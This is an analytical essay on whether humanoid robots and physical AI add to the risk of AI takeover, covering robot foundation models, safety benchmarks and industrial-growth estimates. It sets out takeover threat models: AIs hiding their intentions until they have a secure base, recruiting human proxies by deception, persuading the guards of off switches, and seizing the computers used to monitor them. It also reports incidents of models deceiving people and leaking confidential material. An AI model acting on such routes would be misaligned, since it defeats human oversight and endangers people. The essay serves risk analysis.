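# Do humanoid robots and other physical AI add distinct risks of catastrophe or takeover?

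## Today's robots and what their makers mean by safe

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through its own machinery. Examples include driverless cars, drones and humanoid robots. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places and with tools designed for people. For decades, engineers programmed nearly every robot for one narrow job. Since late 2023, companies have spent billions of dollars to put large, general-purpose AI models in control of robots. They hope to build a robot that can enter an unfamiliar room and do what someone asks in ordinary language.

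Some people who study advanced AI fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes, whether or not people survive. They disagree about how much robots matter to that fear, partly because they conflate separate questions. One is whether an AI needs robots to seize power. Another is whether it needs them to keep power, since someone or something has to keep running the power stations and chip factories it depends on. It is consistent to answer no to the first and yes to the second. Robots might also create dangers of their own, even if an AI could take over without them, for instance by giving a small group of people a force that does not refuse orders.

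An AI with no machinery of its own can still get physical work done through human proxies, people who carry out tasks for it because it has paid, persuaded, deceived or coerced them. Much of the argument about robots depends on how far proxies can substitute for robots, and for how long.

### The Terminator problem

News stories about AI risk often came with a picture of an armed metal monster with red eyes, in the style of the *Terminator* films, and safety advocates spent years trying to get rid of these pictures. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, explains why. The worry is a very capable system whose goals differ from ours, and such a system "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It could outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers and manipulate leaders. Even if nobody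 could ever build a robot, a rich enough AI could pay or trick many people into working for it. The pictures instead suggest that AI becomes dangerous by waking up, turning evil and acquiring a metal body.

I think most of this correction was right, if one takes it as a claim about where the danger starts. 

The argument that AI could be dangerous without robots removed a bad reason for dismissing the subject. It also spared roboticists such as Rodney Brooks, with whom the Future of Life Institute sympathises, from blame for a danger they were not creating, and it countered the mistaken belief that people are safe as long as robots are clumsy.

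But the argument proves less than people sometimes think. It helps explain how an AI that could hire or fool humans might begin to get its way, but not what it would do if those humans stopped cooperating or died. The institute supports its case by saying that humans control tigers because humans are smarter, not stronger. That is true, but humans needed hands, spears and fences to use their intelligence against tigers. The same list also includes lethal autonomous weapons among the controversies worth having, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the slogan about bodies.

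### From pictures and words to movement

The new robots run on robot foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has been trained on a vast amount of images and text to answer questions about pictures. Such a model can identify a watering can and describe its use, but it cannot control a robot's motors.

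Human operators repeatedly steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the movements. Engineers then train the model further on these recordings to predict the operator's next movement from an image and an instruction. Because a language model already works by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, one popular method reassigns the least-used tokens in its vocabulary to represent movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as control by next-token prediction. Other designs attach a separate network that produces the movements. Either way, the robot repeatedly takes in an image, makes a short movement, and takes in another image that shows what changed.

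Engineers call the finished product a vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind (2025) made the first Gemini Robotics model this way, by adding physical actions to the outputs of its general model Gemini 2.0. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the company's newer systems, in which a reasoning model talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while an action model moves the body. Together they can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A smaller version that runs on the robot itself can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed machine from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

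### What the robots can do in late 2026

Performance is uneven but improving fast. In July 2026 Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2 on Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts but from the floor in only 45.7%. With five-fingered hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts and screwed one in in 36%. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and closed a ziplock bag in 40%.

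Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the company's comparisons with an earlier model. The success rate rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

The most practical test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long they took or how fast the line ran. Even small failure rates compound over longer jobs. If a job has ten independent steps, each with a 96% chance of success, the whole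 job has about a 66% chance of success (0.96^10). A factory can station a person nearby to fix the failures, an option that an AI trying to do without people would not have.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much an AI model helps people with no robotics experience. Eight employees formed two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program of the team's own, and finally with software that would let the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team fully reached the last goal, but the team with Claude came much closer. The experiment was very small, with two teams on one day, and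 humans were in charge throughout. Still, it suggests that AI lowers the skill needed to connect software to a robot, which could extend AI's physical reach even without better robot hands.

Few humanoid robots exist yet. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, most of them by Chinese makers. That is too few to staff one large industrial city, though the total for 2026 is probably much higher. Factories had more than four million industrial robots in operation in 2024, but nearly all were arms and other machines that cannot walk from one task to another.

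### Brooks against the humanoids

Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot and a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, thinks investors have badly misjudged humanoid robots. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensors that respond to light contact. When researchers numb a person's fingertips, the person becomes slow and clumsy at lighting a match, even though they can still see it. Brooks argues that most humanoid companies train their models on video and recorded movements, which leave out this sense of touch. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures. Nobody has comparable experience with capturing touch, so he expects more video and movement data to disappoint.

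Makers reply with both hardware and results. The American company Figure says the fingertip sensors in its Figure 03 robot detect a force of three grams. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" for the new model, which is hard to reconcile with a 52% success rate at sweeping. But the strong form of Brooks's argument also faces a problem. Parada describes the July model as converting vision and language into motor control, with no mention of touch, and it could already tie knots, if unreliably. Touch may well determine how reliable robots become at fine work, but they seem able to start doing it without touch.

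Brooks's other argument is about falling, and better training data does less to answer it. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, and a large one puts a lot of energy into its legs to do so. When a correction fails, that energy could injure a bystander. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

The energy of a fall can be estimated by multiplying the robot's mass by gravitational acceleration and by the height through which its centre of mass drops. For a 70-kilogram robot and a drop of 0.9 metres, this gives about 620 joules, roughly the energy of a 6-kilogram bowling ball after falling ten metres. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight and the height of the drop by two, so the fall has sixteen times the energy. The fact that children can safely push over a small humanoid is therefore little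 evidence that a large one is safe.

### The trouble with the off switch

Makers of home robots respond mainly by making the machines light and soft. NEO, 1X's humanoid, weighs about 30 kilograms, so the same drop would release about 265 joules. It has a soft body and tendon-like drives that give way when someone pushes against them. Figure covers its robot in foam and textiles. Makers can also limit the force of each joint so that an arm stops when it meets unexpected resistance. 1X lets a remote human operator take over tasks that NEO cannot yet do.

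These are sensible precautions against collisions, but they barely address what the robot could do on purpose. 1X advertises that NEO can lift about 68 kilograms, more than twice its own weight. Remote supervision protects people only while the right person is at the controls.

A humanoid is harder to stop safely than a factory arm. On a factory arm, the emergency button cuts the power and brakes lock the joints. A balancing robot collapses without power, and freezing in place may also be dangerous if it is carrying something hot or heavy. It is safer for the robot to put down the load and kneel or sit, but that requires power, working sensors and working software, and a fault in one of these may have caused the emergency.

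Existing standards for industrial robots do not deal with this problem adequately. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on one that would, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which must keep balancing themselves to stay upright. It was a working draft in 2025. Its scope is industrial, so even a finished version would not cover humanoids in homes. In the meantime, factories can avoid the problem by keeping walking robots in areas that people do not enter, but this makes the robots much less useful.

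Learned control also makes robots harder to test. A tester can check a conventional robot against a list of programmed movements, but no such list exists for a model that responds to any scene and any sentence. Perlo and colleagues argue that high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing methods of testing and assurance, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification.

### Constitutions for robots

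Google DeepMind has published more than most makers about how it tries to keep such models safe. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, layered in the hope that their holes do not line up. The lowest layer consists of traditional measures such as collision avoidance and force limits. Above that, the company tries to get the model to understand what makes an action harmful. Operational rules govern how people use the robot.

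For the middle layer, researchers at the company wrote "robot constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that the model receives along with its task. pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, traces the idea to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) had AI models draft and amend such rules using real images and hospital injury reports. They then tested models on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an action would be acceptable. With the best generated constitution, the answers agreed with human judgement 84.3% of the time. This result covers only answers to questions, so a model that answers correctly about a knife could still badly control the robot arm holding one.

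Later versions of ASIMOV come closer to testing actions. One uses generated videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous, and tests whether a model recognises the risk and steps in. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced in July 2026, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands to the action model and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The reasoning model can also stop the robot when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind warned that in an earlier generation this feature was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A system is safety-rated if its engineers have shown, by an accepted method, that it fails rarely enough.

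The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as routine ones. When releasing it, the company reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attacks, against 82% for the July reasoning model. 凤凰网 treats these figures as results on the new benchmark, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that the company did not identify the 99.5% as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score. Both attribute the score to Argon, not to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the robot's hands at Mercedes-Benz. At that rate, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and an attacker can try more than once.

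### Moving safely and choosing well

Makers use "safe" to mean two things. Action safety means moving without hitting or crushing anyone. Low weight, padding and force limits all help, and engineers have worked on it for decades. Decision safety means choosing an act that is right in the circumstances, which is the purpose of the constitutions and the ASIMOV tests. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, which is a bad choice even if every movement is smooth and gentle. Sharrock and colleagues found a more serious case in *Butter-Bench* (2025), where a Claude model steering a robot put no one at risk of injury but photographed confidential material and passed it to a user who had asked for it.

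Both kinds of safety concern harm that soon follows from a single act or a short series of acts, so neither directly addresses takeover. An AI gaining control could need thousands of robots to do tasks that are harmless one at a time, such as installing servers, repairing power lines or sorting brackets for a factory that makes more robots. Force limits wouldn't prevent these tasks, and neither would a constitution that forbids injuring people. Resistance to jailbreaks is more relevant, because it concerns whose instructions a robot follows. But it protects much more against outsiders who disguise harmful requests than against an AI or an official who already has the authority to give the robot ordinary orders.

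## Whether an AI could take power without robots

Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known case that an AI could take power without robots in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with one another, leaving aside why they would want to. He also assumes that each system can do roughly what a skilled person can do when working remotely from a computer, without requiring superhuman intelligence.

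### From server to headquarters

Karnofsky begins by arguing that whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough computers to run a great many copies, because training a large model takes far more computation than running it. If training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Both inputs are rough guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would still be 30 million.

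The copies then earn money online, by trading or inventing things, and spend it on hardware to run more copies. They also recruit people through deception, threats or honest offers, such as a promise of better treatment once AIs are in charge. These allies can sign leases, buy land and rent servers. This gives the AIs what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Humans own it on paper, so the authorities have little reason to look inside. From there the AIs develop weapons and infiltrate other people's computers until they can overpower everyone else.

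Karnofsky grants that AIs would find it harder to take power because people could unplug the servers. If the AIs' intentions became obvious early on, humans could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers, so he expects the AIs to behave well until they have a headquarters. After that, people would have to know which machines to switch off, and some of these might be in ordinary company data centres, where the AIs pretend to do useful work. A headquarters could also acquire enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate before attacking it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Running only a few AIs would not remove the danger either, because a single escaped system could multiply on the world's spare computers with little competition.

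This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an alert person could shut the AIs down with a single switch. It is weaker on the early period, when the AIs have to find allies and property without any protection. Karnofsky lists several ways they might do this, but we can't tell from the list how likely any of them is to work.

He answers the objection that AIs have no bodies with an analogy. If a huge population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, we would be right to worry. But robots appear later in his scenario. The AIs operate military equipment remotely, set up manufacturing robots and work with people to produce robots with hidden back doors. His argument gives much stronger support to the claim that an AI could begin a takeover without machinery of its own than to the claim that it could finish one that way.

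Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks an AI could also finish a takeover by persuading people. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that an AI much more intelligent than us could wipe us out "just by talking to us". MIT Sloan quotes him saying earlier that AIs that cannot pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers". He thinks an off switch would fail because the AI would persuade whoever guarded it not to use it. The AI might also interfere with the switch itself, because by then it would be helping to run the data centres.

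Hinton's example is Donald Trump, who he says invaded the US Capitol in 2021 without going there, just by talking to people. Trump was president at the time and had spent years winning the loyalty of the supporters who went in. They held the building for a few hours, but Congress confirmed his election defeat that night, so talking did not keep him in office.

### Permits, workers and suspicion

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that intelligence alone leads to world domination. He argues that control also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In a reply to his readers, he applied this argument to Karnofsky's scenario, asking what an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would do next.

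An AI can't simply start building robot factories. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers with the right skills would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would first require a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce plenty of small arms but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

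Other sceptics point out that governments can freeze bank accounts, and that an AI holding territory openly would face blockades and sanctions. Vladimir Putin has a large state and a nuclear arsenal, yet he still struggles to impose his will on his neighbours. Conquerors such as Napoleon also relied on personal presence and a record of victories, which an AI that appears only on a screen lacks. The AI could work through a human front man, but it would then depend on him.

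These are serious obstacles for an AI that has to build an army from nothing. They matter less in the scenario Karnofsky thinks most likely, in which companies and governments do most of the building because AI is profitable, and then put AI in control of what they have built. One of Lee's readers gave the example of an AI that takes over the software of an Amazon warehouse. It could send goods anywhere without the workers noticing, because they already take directions from a computer.

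Lee accepts that an AI in charge of everything would be dangerous, and he proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree less than it first seems, since much depends on whether people would keep AI out of those systems when doing so costs them money.

### What AI has got people to do so far

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can change people's opinions. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

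The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. But about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. So an AI can persuade strangers to give away a little money they have only just received. Guarding a server hall for years is a much bigger demand,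 and the fading suggests that the AI would have to keep persuading people to do it.

Constant contact might solve that problem, and a field experiment tested something close to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Because chatbots cannot force anyone into an open argument, the researchers think earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

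The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, so the result may be due more to a lack of opportunity than of skill. An AI that steered every conversation towards its goal would have more chances, but people would also be more likely to notice.

Hinton also worries about manipulation, which these experiments only partly measure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. An AI with money may need neither, because it could hire an electrician without changing the electrician's opinions.

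Results outside experiments look even less impressive. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one American campaign's chatbot replied to its text messages. Of those who replied, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Those rates are weak for winning an election, but an AI looking for human proxies wouldn't need to persuade a majority. At the same rates, a million messages would produce 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 long conversations. The danger depends on how many of those people would then break the law or make sacrifices for the AI, which nobody knows.

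Some incidents come closer to what Karnofsky describes. In August 2026, according to KRDO, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code, without anyone prompting it to. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into real computer systems that year. A pending lawsuit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini sent a man to a storage site in Miami.

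Karnofsky's scenario includes deceiving strangers and entering other people's computers, and neither is hypothetical any more. But access to a computer usually lasts only until someone notices, and it gives little physical power unless the computer controls something like an armed robot. Even if the allegation about Gemini is true, getting one man to make one trip falls far short of governing people or keeping a power station staffed with trained workers every day.

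### Machines the size of molecules

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think a superintelligence would not depend on such a staff for long. In their view, it would use people first, then build its own infrastructure with biology or nanotechnology. Nanotechnology here means molecule-sized machines that could build other things, including copies of themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book, explains why they think this is possible.

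Their argument starts from living cells, which show that physics allows tiny machines that copy themselves. Cells already contain working molecular machines. A protein called kinesin walks along fibres inside the cell at up to 200 steps per second, carrying cargo, and ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and they can double their numbers in less than a day.

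The second part of the argument is that evolution often produces poor designs, because it can only make small changes to existing ones, and each change has to be useful by itself. In giraffes, the nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck, round a large artery and back up again, because small, useful changes could not reroute it. Proteins mostly hold their shape through forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. A designer who could plan ahead and choose stronger materials might therefore build machines that work much better than cells, just as aircraft carry far more than birds. Eric Drexler worked out some such designs in his book *Nanosystems* (1992), including factories that would double in number every hour.

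Existing cells are strong evidence that such machines are possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone could invent better ones quickly. One of the website's own examples illustrates the difference. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books would fit into a speck of dust. He was right about the direction of technology, but more than sixty years later, a memory card with a storage element larger than Feynman's speck still holds only about a fifty-seventh of that information.

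Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence with or without nanotechnology, and the takeover story in their book does not include it. But nanotechnology matters a good deal to whether an AI would need robots, because molecular machines could do the work that people or ordinary robots would otherwise have to do. An AI that had them could skip the years of building factories that Lee thinks would expose it.

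### How much thinking can replace testing

Critics, including Drexler, expect nanotechnology to need many experiments and extensive laboratory work, much of it probably done by robots. If so, it would be a poor way to avoid needing robots. Sceptics also doubt that an AI could develop it quickly, because ordinary engineering is slow. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and a new chip factory takes years even when its builders have experience. AlphaZero mastered Go in about a day by playing against itself, but scientists cannot learn how a new material behaves through self-play.

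MIRI concedes part of this. The website's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, making it only two and a half times as fast, because choosing the groceries would still take an hour.

The same arithmetic applies to any project. If a fraction *w* of the original time is spent waiting for physical results, faster thinking alone can speed the project up by at most a factor of 1/*w*. For example, if building and testing accounted for only a tenth of the fifteen years spent on the F-35, the project would still have taken eighteen months with infinitely fast thinking.

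MIRI replies that intelligence also shortens the wait. A better thinker can find the answer in old data, invent a quicker test, run many tests at once or design something that works whichever theory turns out to be true. The website gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but careful physicists did not need to wait for that, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The website also cites the Human Genome Project, which used better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in its final two years.

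The comparison with Einstein understates the difficulty of designing molecular machines. The motions of planets provide unusually clean data, while designers of molecular machines have to deal with huge numbers of parts jostling one another. The genome project finished ahead of schedule, but it still took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen.

Protein design gives a limited indication of current AI capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that about 11% of the proteins designed with its GPT-6 models bound their targets, and only laboratory testing showed which ones. If each design has an independent 11% chance of success, a batch of twenty has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that works (1 − 0.89^20), which fits MIRI's point about running many tests at once. But binding a target is far simpler than self-replication, and a machine with many parts needs all of them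 to work together.

I would assess this one technology at a time, as *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI) suggests, rather than from general principles. That means stating what the AI can do and what physical equipment it has, then estimating how long it would take to develop the technology. For nanotechnology, the development time probably depends heavily on the equipment.

### Christiano's "more boring ways"

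Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also fears an AI takeover but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how it would happen. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that AI systems will improve gradually and publicly because developers train them to do impressive things. Training would select against a system that hid its abilities while it waited to strike. So by the time any AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, there would already be other AI systems that would either "kill humans in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development.

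In the second case, the nanotechnology would arrive in a world that already had much better technology, and perhaps better defences. Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond, a view closer to Lee's.

He thinks it is quite possible that people will speed up an AI coup by letting AI systems control killer robots. But he thinks the coup would come less than a year earlier if killer robots were everywhere and AI controlled everything than if AI were involved only in research and development.

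Takeover would not necessarily have to wait for robots. Christiano says only that they might bring a coup forward, and in the same essay he writes that if very powerful unaligned AI systems were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future. The short gap suggests that keeping AI out of weapons would gain less time than Lee hopes. But Christiano gives no calculation for the gap, and anyone who expects factories and experiments to be slow will expect a longer one.

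An AI could also take power through people and still depend on them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving humans, but would need machines that run independently of humans to rule a world without them. Lee has since debated how soon such machines could exist with the researcher Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Until they do, the AI's human subjects could stop repairing the power lines, though they would also suffer in the blackout.

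## Robots that build robots, and AI that no longer needs people

How long such an AI would need people depends largely on how fast robots could multiply. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots. It is the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

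### Three stages

In the first stage, which needs no new robots, AI directs human manual workers, watching through cameras they wear and telling them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, three from running firms better, and two from moving office workers into manual jobs once AI does their office work. Tenfold looks high, because these factors probably overlap (running a firm better partly means helping its workers get more done) and the extra workers would need extra tools.

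In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, including those who make robots. A network of factories would build the new robots, with some machines making parts for the machines that make other machines, and no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, but more specialised designs would later be cheaper.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Small things, such as bacteria, can usually copy themselves faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar expect designers to keep shrinking the machines. They consider days or weeks a plausible lower limit on doubling times, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The dispute over how much laboratory work nanotechnology would need also applies to this stage.

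They expect all this to start later than an intelligence explosion because physical work is more varied than AI research and leaves fewer records to train on. They also expect it to run more slowly. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while they guess that a comparable doubling in robot technology takes one to four years. And once a company has trained a good AI, it can run millions of copies, but it has to build each robot even after it has perfected the design.

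### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

One of their estimates treats a robot as an investment. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, which triples the hours, and under expert AI control it might do twice as much per hour. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. If all the earnings went into more robots, the number of robots would double in about that time.

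But the price of $100,000 assumes that the factories already exist. Owners normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the whole system has to double in one year, the factory has to pay for itself in that year, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. With a two-year doubling, it is five times as high. A robot could roughly cover that, since two years of its work would be worth $480,000. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year by assuming that half the present cost of a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do almost for free.

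They put more weight on a cross-check from American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The text prints billions, but trillions are clearly meant.) If all that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less. But manufacturers buy ore and electricity from other industries, so a self-copying economy would have to copy the mines and power stations too. If these need more capital per dollar of output than factories do, doubling would take longer.

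Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time, with "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Over six years, the stock would grow 64-fold with a one-year doubling time and fourfold with a three-year doubling time. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### When the doubling speeds up

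Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, and cheaper robots can multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar think the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Three doublings would match the economy as a whole. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. Costs would then halve after about 3.1 doublings, which implies almost the same figure. He also gives a range of 5 to 40% for other industries, and at 5%, halving the cost would take more than thirteen doublings.

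Suppose there are 100,000 robots, the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. After 5.25 years there are about 51 million robots (100,000 × 2^9). If the doubling time had stayed at one year, there would be fewer than four million.

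The same rule gives an infinite number of robots after six years, so growth must hit some limit. Energy would eventually limit it, but Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids. The result also depends heavily on guesses about how long the first doubling takes and how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, reaching 51 million robots takes two years. If the first doubling takes three years and the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, it takes 21 years.

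The calculation also assumes that robots can do every job in the loop. If people still have to do 1% of the work, a fixed human workforce can support at most a hundredfold expansion, which is less than seven doublings. Any part that is hard to make could limit growth in the same way.

### Gears and horsepower

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, identifies precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, as the scarcest robot parts. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. If robot makers bought the entire current supply of reducers, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

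Suppose demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots could now do most manual jobs. Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. These estimates assume that ordinary people run everything and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they describe the run-up to an industrial explosion better than the explosion itself.

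Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, think "intelligence explosion" is a misleading idea. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu compares it to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", when many other changes mattered besides engines. On this view, more AI thinking raises output only as far as other inputs grow with it, and a large part of those inputs is physical work.

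This is a good reason to doubt that AI confined to data centres would transform the economy alone, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth once robots work well. The more physical labour limits the economy, the more there is to gain from automating it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, told 80,000 Hours that the bottlenecks sceptics name might keep growth below 1,000% a year but wouldn't necessarily keep it near 2%.

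### Car factories and robot armies

The researcher Carl Shulman described a faster version of the buildup on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. The car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, which together weigh as much as about a billion human-sized robots. In his scenario, AI would coach inexperienced people through converting the factories, and Shulman expects the number of robots to double in less than a year at first and then within months. He accounts for the tenfold rise in factory costs but expects mass production and free AI labour to cancel it out. But weight is a poor guide to what a car factory can make, because a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times the present supply of the scarcest gears.

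The power supply would have to grow as well. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman notes that the best solar panels already take less than a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them. He thinks that with another tenfold improvement, the energy supply could double in about a month.

Shulman thinks military rivalry would push governments into this even if they understood the danger. A country that stayed out would soon be helpless against one with a vastly larger industry. A government with a lead of a year or two would have time to wait before building a robot army, but it would be more tempted to build one as its rivals caught up. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one.

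In the takeover Shulman describes in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, AI systems first gain control of the computers that people use to monitor and train them. People keep getting good news and keep building robots. Eventually, a largely automated military disobeys an order. Robots make the takeover irreversible in this scenario, but people had already lost their chance to prevent it when they lost control of the software.

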